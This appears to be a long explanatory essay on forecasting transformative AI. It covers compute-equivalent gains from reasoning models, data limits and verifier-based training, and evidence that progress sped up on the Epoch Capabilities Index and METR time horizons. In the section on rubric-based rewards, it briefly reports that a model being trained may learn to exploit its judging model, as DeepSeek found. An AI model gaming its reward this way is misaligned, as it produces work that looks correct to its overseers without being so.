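Suppose a base model scores 50% and b is 1. If reasoning training raises the score to 73%, the log-odds rise from 0 to 1, and the gain is equivalent to 10x the training compute. If the score rises to 95%, the log-odds rise to 2.94, and the gain is equivalent to nearly 900x. The table shows how these results change if the slope is half or twice as steep.

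| Score after reasoning training | Gain if b = 0.5 | Gain if b = 1 | Gain if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.5x | 2.5x | 1.6x |
| 73% | 100x | 10x | 3.2x |
| 95% | 770,000x | 880x | 30x |

The same scores can therefore convert to very different compute-equivalent gains. When the slope is shallow, extra pretraining raises the benchmark score only slightly, so matching even a modest improvement would take an enormous amount of it.

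The estimate is also very sensitive to small errors in scores near the top of the scale. With b at 1, a score of 97% instead of 95% raises the gain from 880x to about 3,000x. On a test with 200 questions, the difference is four answers. Near the middle, the same two-point difference changes the gain by a factor of only about 1.2.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied this procedure to early reasoning models in an August 2025 article, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a sigmoid relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their training compute. They paired GPT-4o with reasoning models that OpenAI may have built from it: o1-preview, o1 at medium and high effort, and o3 at high effort. The tests were GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 (competition problems), and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME).

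On GPQA Diamond, o1 at high effort scored as well as the curve predicts for a GPT model with about nine times GPT-4o's training compute. Ho and Berg also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer directly or after "extended thinking". The gains for both companies' models were broadly equivalent to between 1x and 100x more training compute, with a central estimate of around 10x. They think reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer on these benchmarks, which holds if the transformer was worth 7x, the 2024 estimate, but not if it was worth several hundred times.

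The denominator of the 9x figure is GPT-4o's compute, which excludes the compute used for reasoning training. Ho and Berg expect that this training added less than 20%. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites Ege Erdil's estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of its base model's pretraining compute. That is well above the 3.75% that Khatri and colleagues give for R1-Zero. An extra 20% would only lower the gain from 9x to 7.5x.

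A gain equivalent to 10x more training compute on some benchmarks is not unusual for a technique applied after pretraining. Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques from before reasoning models and found that most were worth more than 5x. They often had too little data to fit a curve, so they gave only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times more compute to train, so the tools were worth more than 20x on those benchmarks.

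| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9x on many benchmarks | 10x |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | Over 26x on a maths benchmark | 200x |
| A search-based agent called LATS | Over 10x on a programming benchmark | About 80x |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10x on a range of benchmarks | No increase |
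| InstructGPT, which learned from human feedback | Over 3,900x at following instructions, none on many language tests | No increase |

InstructGPT's result shows why a large gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of overall progress. Human feedback clearly did not make the model as useful as one with 3,900 times the compute. Extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything, while techniques like human feedback often help with a much narrower range of tasks.

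Reasoning gains seem to be broader than most. Ho and Berg looked at every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for both a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart. Scores essentially didn't improve on about 10% of them, and on most of the others the average score rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models did little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, and OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was barely better than GPT-4o at personal writing.

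Gains also varied between benchmarks where reasoning did help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain with the longest thinking budget was four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. A forecaster who wants a single number has to decide which benchmark most resembles the work of a transformative model, and can't determine that from the study. Most benchmarks consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, the kind reasoning models do best on.

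### A controlled comparison

When Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on software progress in February 2026, Ho and Berg's estimate was still the only one on its list specifically for reasoning models. Such estimates are difficult partly because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. A commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* points out that this leaves forecasters with two poor options: fitting a curve to GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came before reasoning training, or using open models.

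An experiment with small open models provides a rough check. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on answers from a much larger model. They trained one version of each on direct answers and another on answers with written reasoning. The larger model answered the same questions both times, so the training data for the two versions differed only in the form of the answers.

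On open-ended maths questions, the 3-billion-parameter model with reasoning scored 55.4%, slightly above the 14-billion-parameter model without it (53.6%). If both were pretrained on the same amount of text, the larger model took nearly five times as much compute, so reasoning was worth at least that much. The smallest model gained less. With reasoning, this 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 22.4%, below the 1.5-billion-parameter model without it (24.1%), which implies a gain of less than 3x. On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning lowered the smallest model's score from 49.6% to 43.5%, so its gain was below 1x.

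These results fit Epoch AI's range, but the models learned by imitating a stronger reasoner, without reinforcement learning. Boizard and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion about reasoning, because the reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times longer than the direct answers and so took much more compute to learn from. On open-ended maths, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers did about as well as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning, and used 1.6 times less training compute. Their compute figures appear to cover only this last stage of training. Including pretraining, which usually takes far more compute, would favour the smaller model, so for a forecast of total training compute, the experiment is more favourable to reasoning than their conclusion suggests.

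### Problems with the fitted curve

Ho and Berg had so little data that their estimate comes from only two companies' models, and they partly guessed which models to pair. They couldn't fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok because too few of those models had known compute and scores. Meta's Llama family had enough models but no clear reasoning version, and nobody had compute estimates for Google's Gemini.

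OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, in which case the calculation counts any improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 as a reasoning gain. Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. But Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off as an "upgraded version" of the older model, which could include other changes. DeepSeek published its methods, but comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training either, because V3 learned partly from the output of an earlier version of R1 and so already had some of the benefit.

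Mistaken pairs like these would probably make the gain look too large, but another flaw makes it look too small. Newer GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute caused the whole improvement, which makes the slope too steep. If half of the slope in the invented example came from better methods, the true slope would be 0.5, and the improvement from 50% to 73% would be worth 100x more compute instead of 10x.

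Researchers could avoid most of these problems by training every model themselves, as Shen and colleagues did with chess. They knew how much compute was used to train each model and could test the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The benefit of reinforcement learning grew with the amount of pretraining, so no single multiplier would fit those models.

A very large compute-equivalent gain also refers to a pretraining run that no developer could carry out. Under Chinchilla scaling, training text should grow with the square root of compute, so a model with 880 times the compute needs about 30 times as much text. For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that would be about 440 trillion. Ho and Berg accept that such runs may be "purely fictional" because there isn't enough data. Developers could add text generated by other models, but that would probably change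 the curve.

This matters less for a gain of 10x, which would take about three times as much text. The conversion is still meaningful, because a forecaster only needs a common unit. But the unit depends on a curve that researchers fitted to smaller models, and a lack of data is one reason the curve might not hold for larger ones.

### Training or longer thinking

The size of the gain depends on how much thinking the tester allows, because a reasoning model benefits from longer answers as well as better training. Ho and Berg generally found larger gains when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a larger token budget, so an estimate without a stated budget is incomplete.

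One analysis tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. Because the two gains multiply, dividing the gain with thinking by the gain without it gives the contribution of longer thinking. Training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally. For a total gain of 10x, an even split means about 3.2x from each.

However, even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the apparent training gain could come from longer answers. Switching extended thinking on lengthened its output by a further 10 to 20 times.

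In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord divides the gain differently using the same data. He plots the score against the number of tokens and compares the two models at equal length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises steadily with the logarithm of the token count, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls only slightly below that line. He concludes that training brought a notable improvement at a fixed length, but that most of the gain came from using about 30 times as many tokens. On the AIME-style test, his line rises from 20% to 80% as tokens increase 100-fold. At that rate, using two to three times as many tokens adds 9 to 14 percentage points by itself.

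*Thinking Leakage* (2026) gives another reason not to treat the score without thinking as a clean measure of training. It tested models that can reason at length but had that mode switched off. Further training improved their direct answers, but between 42% and 79% of the improvement depended on reasoning behaviour already present in the model's thinking mode. These percentages don't transfer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Ho and Berg's comparison, because that model had no thinking mode.

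Ord also cites two earlier studies, both of which estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute is equivalent to about 100 times more training compute. At that rate, using 30 times as many tokens would be equivalent to about 10 times more training compute, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. Better reasoning at a given length would then account for almost none of the gain. One study used board games, so the match may be a coincidence.

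There may be no correct way to split the gain between training and longer thinking. Ho and Berg have scores for the older model with short answers and for the newer model with short and long ones, but none for the older model writing 30 times as much. The older model would probably have used the extra length badly, in which case longer thinking helps only because of the training. A forecaster can then attribute the whole gain to training or most of it to thinking, depending on which change comes first in the calculation, so the total is more reliable than either share.

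### The recurring cost

Ord objects that the two sources of improvement have very different costs, because a developer pays for training once but for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. He estimates that early reasoning models cost about 1.01 times as much to train as their base models, while most of their headline results took about 30 times as much inference. Leading companies were already spending more on running models than on training them.

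A hypothetical company spends $100 million to train a model and $200 million a year to run it. By Ord's figures, adding reasoning raises the training cost by $1 million and the running cost to $6 billion a year for the same number of answers. A tenfold larger pretraining run would instead add a one-time cost of $900 million. The resulting model would have about three times as many parameters, so the running cost would rise to about $630 million a year. Both routes count as the same 10x gain in training compute in a forecast, but the reasoning model costs almost ten times as much to run.

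Cotra's model calculates the date on which a project can afford the training run, and she uses that date as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. The objection affects only this use of the date, because a model too expensive to run widely might not change the economy much, even if its training was cheap.

The best reply is that these costs fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year, because of cheaper hardware, smaller models and shorter reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about 3x.

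If prices fall 5x to 10x a year, a 30-fold increase in running cost disappears in about one and a half to two years, which makes reasoning compare less badly with pretraining. If a reasoning gain equivalent to 10x training compute brings a capability forward by about a year, the reasoning model costs 30 times the old price to run when it first appears, but only three to six times a year later. By then the company could have afforded the pretrained equivalent, which would cost about three times the old price to run. The extra running cost therefore falls mostly in the period before the pretrained model would have existed.

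This calculation assumes that the price trend continues. Epoch AI warns that very small models may never have strong general abilities, that heavily distilled models are often more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their performance. It also accepts much of Ord's account. Reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting a model use longer outputs, and those tasks are expensive at first. Whether they are too expensive depends partly on what a person would charge for the same work.

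### Whether the gain can be repeated

Ord also argues that further reinforcement learning will produce much smaller gains than the first round did. In OpenAI's o1 charts, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the same proportional increase in reinforcement learning raises the score about half as much, a tenfold increase is worth about three times as much inference. At his exchange rate between inference and training, that tenfold increase equals a little over twice as much pretraining compute.

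This took little extra compute for the gain it produced while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total. In the table, reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold at each step.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute | Equivalent increase in pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09x | 2.2x |
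| From 10% to 100% | 1.8x | 2.2x |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5x | 2.2x |

By the third step, developers would do better to spend the compute on pretraining, if they had the data. In November 2025, Ord thought that xAI had already reached the end of the second step with Grok 4 and that other companies were close to it.

Epoch AI considers the evidence for this slope thin because it comes from a few points on OpenAI's charts and because the companies have probably improved their methods since. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their own method improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO. If the slope doubled, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would be equivalent to a 4.6x increase in pretraining compute, and the gain from the third step would nearly match the compute it used. Either way, a forecaster should not treat the 10x gain from the first reasoning models as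 a yearly rate.

### What a single gain does to the date

With effective compute growing 10.7x a year, a one-time 10x gain brings the forecast date forward by about a year. The table also covers gains of other sizes and the slower growth of 3.6x a year that Cotra and Davidson expected.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Date moves forward at 10.7x a year | Date moves forward at 3.6x a year |
|---|---|---|
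| 3.2x (half of the central estimate) | 6 months | 11 months |
| 10x (central estimate) | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 100x (top of the range) | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 880x (invented example) | 2.9 years | 5.3 years |

The uncertainty about the method therefore has a limited effect on the forecast. Epoch AI's whole range, from no gain to 100x, moves the date by less than two years at the faster growth rate. Counting only the half that Ho and Berg attribute to training changes the date by about six months.

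This gain can be added to the 10.7x trend without double counting because the algorithmic part of that trend comes from pretraining. According to Astral Codex Ten, the effect of reasoning models is probably too small to explain much of Cotra's error, and a year is indeed a small part of the gap between 2052 and the corrected models' dates of around 2030.

Using a single multiplier assumes that growth continues at the old rate after the gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-off jump for reasoning models on three of four capability measures, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. If effective compute also grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time remaining until the forecast date would halve. For any forecast more than two years away, that would bring the date forward by more than the 10x jump does.

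## Training signal from verifiers as a way round data limits

Cotra's formula gives the amount of feedback a model needs, and in setting her dates she assumes that a developer who can afford the computation can also get the feedback. She mentions this assumption in passing when she blames small models and short horizons for the limited success of meta-learning, "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck". She told Filan that a lack of data or environments (settings, usually simulated, in which a model can act and get feedback) might delay transformative AI beyond her dates. Karnofsky similarly wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that developers have to find a way to give a model a huge number of tries at the key task, and he thought this might prove prohibitively difficult.

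Cotra's formula requires about 650 trillion units of feedback for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, her central estimate. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), which builds on her report, estimates that matching the brain would require between 10¹² and 10²⁶ data points, whereas GPT-3 learned from 3 × 10¹¹ tokens. People could label or supervise only a tiny fraction of this data. The essay suggests that the rest could come from simulation, which takes little compute compared with running the model, or from self-play, which takes more.

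### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate is about 20 times what DeepSeek used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Cotra's central model needs about twice this stock if each unit of feedback in her formula is one token, and about ten times the stock if each unit is a second of reading. With an hour-long horizon, it would need far more text than any collection of human writing could supply.

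If the trends of 2024 continue, the estimate gives an 80% chance that developers will use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how they divide compute between parameters and data. If they divide it most efficiently, the text is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. Training smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, uses up the stock sooner.

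The stock of usable text also depends on data methods. In 2022 the same team expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They moved the date later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that a model can learn from the same text several times.

Progress would continue for a while after the text ran out, because developers could keep adding parameters without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would let developers use up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off. If physical compute kept growing at its past rate of 3.6x a year, that would take at least three and a half years. The researchers thought progress after 2030 would need new techniques, and expected developers to find them because scarcity would draw more investment into data. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI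 also expects developers to be able to overcome the data shortage, using images, video and synthetic (model-generated) data. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times more compute than the largest at the time of writing.

When Villalobos and colleagues wrote their paper, synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as maths and programming, where a program can often check the answer.

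### How a verifier turns compute into data

Reasoning training needs only problems and a verifier, rather than the human-written text that pretraining needs. Using more compute to generate attempts at those problems therefore produces more training material.

Board games need the least human input. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, so AlphaZero could generate as many games as DeepMind had compute for. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the network plays against a copy of itself that improves at the same rate. Cotra thought this might work in much richer settings. Her example was an OpenAI experiment in which two teams played hide-and-seek in a simple simulated world and developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

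Maths and programming have verifiers, such as unit tests and answer checks, instead of an opponent. A proof checker doesn't need a known answer. It accepts a proof in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules, so a model can train even on problems that nobody has solved. The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant, so somebody still has to make sure it does.

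A model can also write its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both set and solve small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or working out which input produced it. Running the program showed whether an answer was correct. The model earned a reward for setting a puzzle only if it solved that puzzle sometimes but not always, which reproduces some of the effect of an evenly matched opponent. The trained models improved at maths as well as programming without any human-written problems in this stage of training, though they had already learned from human text.

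Verified data can also be better than anything people could demonstrate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, so experts can build environments in which a model produces better solutions than they could write themselves. Filtering web pages can't do this because it only selects from what people have already written.

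### What is still scarce

Problems wear out as a model improves, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones that the model can still sometimes solve.

Reliable verifiers matter most on hard problems. Suppose a set of unit tests passes every correct program but also 2% of wrong ones. If the model writes a correct program half the time, only about 2% of the programs that pass are wrong. If it succeeds 1% of the time, about two thirds of them are wrong, and training mostly rewards wrong programs. A verifier that works well for today's problems may therefore be too unreliable for the harder ones a better model needs.

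Environments also take a lot of human work. According to SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, they need large amounts of data and carefully chosen tasks, and those that teach a model to use a computer need a lot of rote software engineering. Forethought describes several companies that do such work. The startup Mechanize builds environments out of real software systems, and Scale AI has moved from crowdsourced labelling to hiring experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

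Whether the cost matters depends on how many tasks developers need. If a specialist takes two days to build and test one task and charges $1,000 a day (both invented figures), 10,000 tasks cost $20 million, which a company training a frontier model could easily afford. A million tasks cost $2 billion. The number needed depends on how well skills transfer. Developers may need few tasks if training on software projects also makes a model good at accounting and experimental design, but they may need far more if each skill requires its own tasks.

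Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes an optimistic scenario in which AI becomes good enough at research to generate its own training data and environments, and then develops a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. The article argues that this scenario overlooks many difficulties that would slow progress significantly.

Forethought also expects data to slow such a process but not stop it, mainly because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. This is good reason to think that an efficient algorithm developed on virtual tasks would work elsewhere. The argument doesn't help much with present methods, because developers need the environments now and nobody has such an algorithm.

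### How much information a check provides

A pass-or-fail result contains very little information. If the model passes with probability p, the average information per attempt, in bits, is

information = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A single check provides at most one bit of information on average, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It provides less when the result is predictable.

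| Success rate | Average information per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 88 |

When a model succeeds 1% of the time, each success carries 6.6 bits because it is surprising. But the model fails 99 times out of 100, and each failure carries only about 0.0145 bits because it was expected. The length of the attempt makes no difference, because a solution of 10,000 tokens gets a single result, just as a solution of ten tokens does.

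In pretraining, every token provides feedback. If the model gave a probability of one quarter to the token that came next, that token carries 2 bits of information, and 10,000 such tokens carry 20,000 bits. A reasoning attempt of the same length provides at most 1 bit on average, or 0.08 bits at a 1% success rate. In this example, pretraining provides between 20,000 and 250,000 times as much information per token.

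An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast separates the two causes of this gap:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Reinforcement learning provides fewer samples per FLOP than pretraining because the model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets one result. For most of training, each sample also contains much less information. Shorter attempts raise the number of samples per FLOP, and choosing problems that the model solves about half the time raises the bits per sample.

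Toby Ord makes the same kind of comparison in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). By his estimate, an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less to learn from than an hour of pretraining. This supports his view that further reinforcement learning will bring poor returns.

Cotra's horizon length expresses much the same idea, since a longer attempt costs more compute but still counts as one data point.

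Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold while providing little information. The model's 5.3 million solutions provided at most one bit each, or about 660 kilobytes in total. Pretraining had provided about 30 trillion bits, assuming 2 bits per token. Reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, so it provided about 200,000 times less information per unit of compute, which is well within Ord's range.

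Counting bits is therefore a poor way to predict gains. Much of the information in web text is detail, such as names and wording, that hardly matters for solving problems, whereas whether an answer is correct is directly relevant. The result also fits the view that reasoning training mostly makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, because choosing among existing abilities takes far less information than building new ones.

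AlphaZero suggests that a few bits of feedback per attempt may be enough to build new abilities. It started from random play, and each game ended in only a win, loss or draw. But its search also gave the network a better move to imitate at every position. This extra computation used the rules of the game to produce much richer feedback than the final result alone. Reasoning training as DeepSeek describes it has no such search, so it depends much more on the final check.

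Ord's argument also explains why reinforcement learning needs so much compute better than it explains why performance improves slowly. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic chart would lie further to the right but be just as steep. For the curve to be flatter, this compute disadvantage has to grow during training. It does grow if solutions get longer, as R1-Zero's did, but Ord accepts that this can explain only part of the difference.

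### Tasks without a clear check

A transformative model would have to do many things that no program can easily check, such as writing persuasively, judging which research idea is promising or running a long project. If reasoning training helped only with maths and programming, a large compute-equivalent gain on those subjects would be of little use in predicting when such a model will arrive.

The benefits of reasoning training spread somewhat to other kinds of task. Reasoning models barely improved on the fiction-writing test, but several beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, but it had a reputation for good writing and OpenAI probably used more compute to train it. Reasoning models also did notably better on VPCT, a test that involves interpreting images. Ho and Berg, who wrote the Epoch AI article on these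 results, thought that how easily answers can be checked probably explained much of the pattern, but they found it hard to predict how much reasoning would help on any particular benchmark.

Developers can also build a check for tasks that lack one. They write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have another model check each answer against every item. A rubric for medical advice might give points for asking how long the symptoms have lasted and subtract them for recommending a dangerous dose. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used this method on medical and science questions and found that it worked better than having the judging model give each answer a single overall rating.

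A rubric with 20 independent items can provide up to 20 bits per attempt instead of one, which partly answers Ord's objection. But rubrics also bring back some of the problems that verifiers were supposed to solve. Somebody has to know what a good answer looks like, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge, as DeepSeek found.

OpenAI's work on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs, used general techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. Epoch AI saw this as an early sign that reasoning training could expand beyond easily checked answers. The work is weaker evidence that such training could extend to strategy or fiction, because expert mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

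In September 2026, Forethought wrote that generalisation from reinforcement learning "still seems to be fairly limited". This is an impression, not a measurement, but it agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that training on maths had less predictable effects on programming and planning. If generalisation stays limited, automating AI research may require separate data for most parts of the work, which developers could get by recording researchers' screens or building many environments. Code is plentiful, but much less data demonstrates good judgement about what to research.

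Long projects, such as research, are difficult because a result may take months and may depend partly on luck. Intermediate checks would provide more feedback, but they help only if somebody can recognise good progress before the project ends.

### Where verifiers belong in the forecast

One way to fit verifiers into Cotra's framework is to treat them as a source of the data she assumed developers would have. They would then remove a reason for delay but add nothing to the algorithmic-progress term. Forethought's account of 2025 supports this view, because it holds that a shortage of good web text made progress slower than it would otherwise have been, while new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. If so, some of the reasoning gain replaced progress that developers could no longer get from pretraining, and a forecaster who adds the whole gain to a pretraining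 trend that assumes unlimited text will get a date that is too early.

Gains from verifiers can also count as algorithmic progress in data. A verifier that keeps correct solutions works like a filter that keeps good web pages, and better data may already account for much of the measured efficiency trend. Forethought warns that the same rate may not continue, because developers have so far improved data mostly by extracting what human experts already know, and producing data better than the best experts could provide will be harder. Forethought expects this to cause a one-time slowdown, which may be small because data in many areas is already approaching the level of the best experts and progress there plausibly hasn't slowed.

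The most serious problem for the forecast is that environments may be a separate input. Cotra's model has no term for the number of useful tasks with reliable checks. If that number limits progress, cheaper chips won't bring the date forward by much.

This is a much smaller problem if developers can buy the environments they need. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that leading developers spent far more on compute than on data, and expected the reverse if data became the bottleneck. A forecaster can include the cost of environments in a project's budget. If environments took half the budget, the project could buy only half as much compute. With effective compute growing 10.7x a year, the forecast date would slip by three or four months. Even if environments took nine tenths, it would slip by only about a year.

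Money helps less when feedback takes a long time. A company can pay for many drug trials at once, but it still has to wait for the patients' results before a model can learn from them. If a transformative model needs a lot of slow feedback like this, a compute-based forecast will predict its arrival too early, even if it estimates the cost of the training run accurately.

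## Whether AI progress changed pace when reasoning models arrived

The effect of reasoning models on a forecast depends largely on whether they brought a one-time gain or a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Researchers have looked for such an increase in two long-running measures, one based on benchmark scores and the other on the length of tasks that models can complete. Both show faster progress since 2024, but it is less clear what caused the change and whether it will last.

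### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) continues the method that Ho and colleagues developed for putting models on a single scale. Epoch AI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four results for each model. The underlying formula is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known results at once.

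This allows comparisons between models that have no useful benchmark in common. Suppose a is 1, an old model scores 50% on an easy test, and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. If a third model scores 95% on the easy test and 5% on the hard one, it is 2.9 units above the old model and 2.9 below the new one, so the old and new models are 5.9 units apart. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

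To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 points at which the best score rose. It fitted two straight lines that met at a single date, tried 5,000 dates, and found that 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The best score rose by 8.3 index points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as fast. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, 90% of the estimates of this ratio lay between 1.3 and 3.1.

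Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used statistical tests that penalise the extra flexibility. These gave moderate evidence for two lines, with a Bayes factor of 5.7. Some early scores are very uncertain, and GPT-4's could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133.

The breakpoint comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the 90% interval for the breakpoint's date ends on 19 August. Taken literally, this means progress sped up before reasoning models arrived, and part of the speedup did come before them. The best score rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, then by five points in May 2024 with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model.

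But the method also tends to put the date too early if there was a jump, because the two lines have to meet and so can't represent a sudden rise. Suppose progress followed the old line until September 2024, then jumped by three points and continued on the steeper line. The steeper line, extended backwards, would cross the old one about five months before the jump. The best score did rise abruptly that autumn, from 132 to 136 with o1-mini and to 142 with o1 in December.

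The faster pace has continued with 2026 models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, the highest score at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In its analysis of the frontier trend, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 6-point rate is a poor estimate of how fast scores would have risen without reasoning training, because developers moved much of their effort to reasoning models.

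### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the other series in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. For each AI model, it then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of completing a task to the time the task takes humans. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

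A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them faster. A model's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

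In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table shows how long the best horizon took to double on each set of tasks. For the full series, METR had to reuse its old values for models from before 2023.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
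| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The horizon has therefore grown about 2.2 times as fast since 2024 as over the whole period, on a logarithmic scale. METR gives no confidence interval for the shortest period, which has the fewest models. Epoch AI looked for a breakpoint in the older data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, the month after o1-preview was released. This acceleration is smaller than the one in the index, but its timing better fits the arrival of reasoning models.

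On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even if the newest values fell by the full 20% and the oldest stayed the same, the doubling time since 2024 would lengthen only from 89 days to about 93.

A more serious problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the newest models. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model completes nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50% lies beyond most of the data. The series therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed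 after the spring of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from that November, also reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Other explanations

Larger training runs do not explain the change. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about three times as much as GPT-4, whereas the long-run trend of 3.6x a year would have given more than 20x over the same period. GPT-5 also took less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused more on post-training a smaller model. Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, yet it scored lower on the index and had a shorter time horizon. These figures cover only final training runs, so spending on experiments, data and inference could still have contributed.

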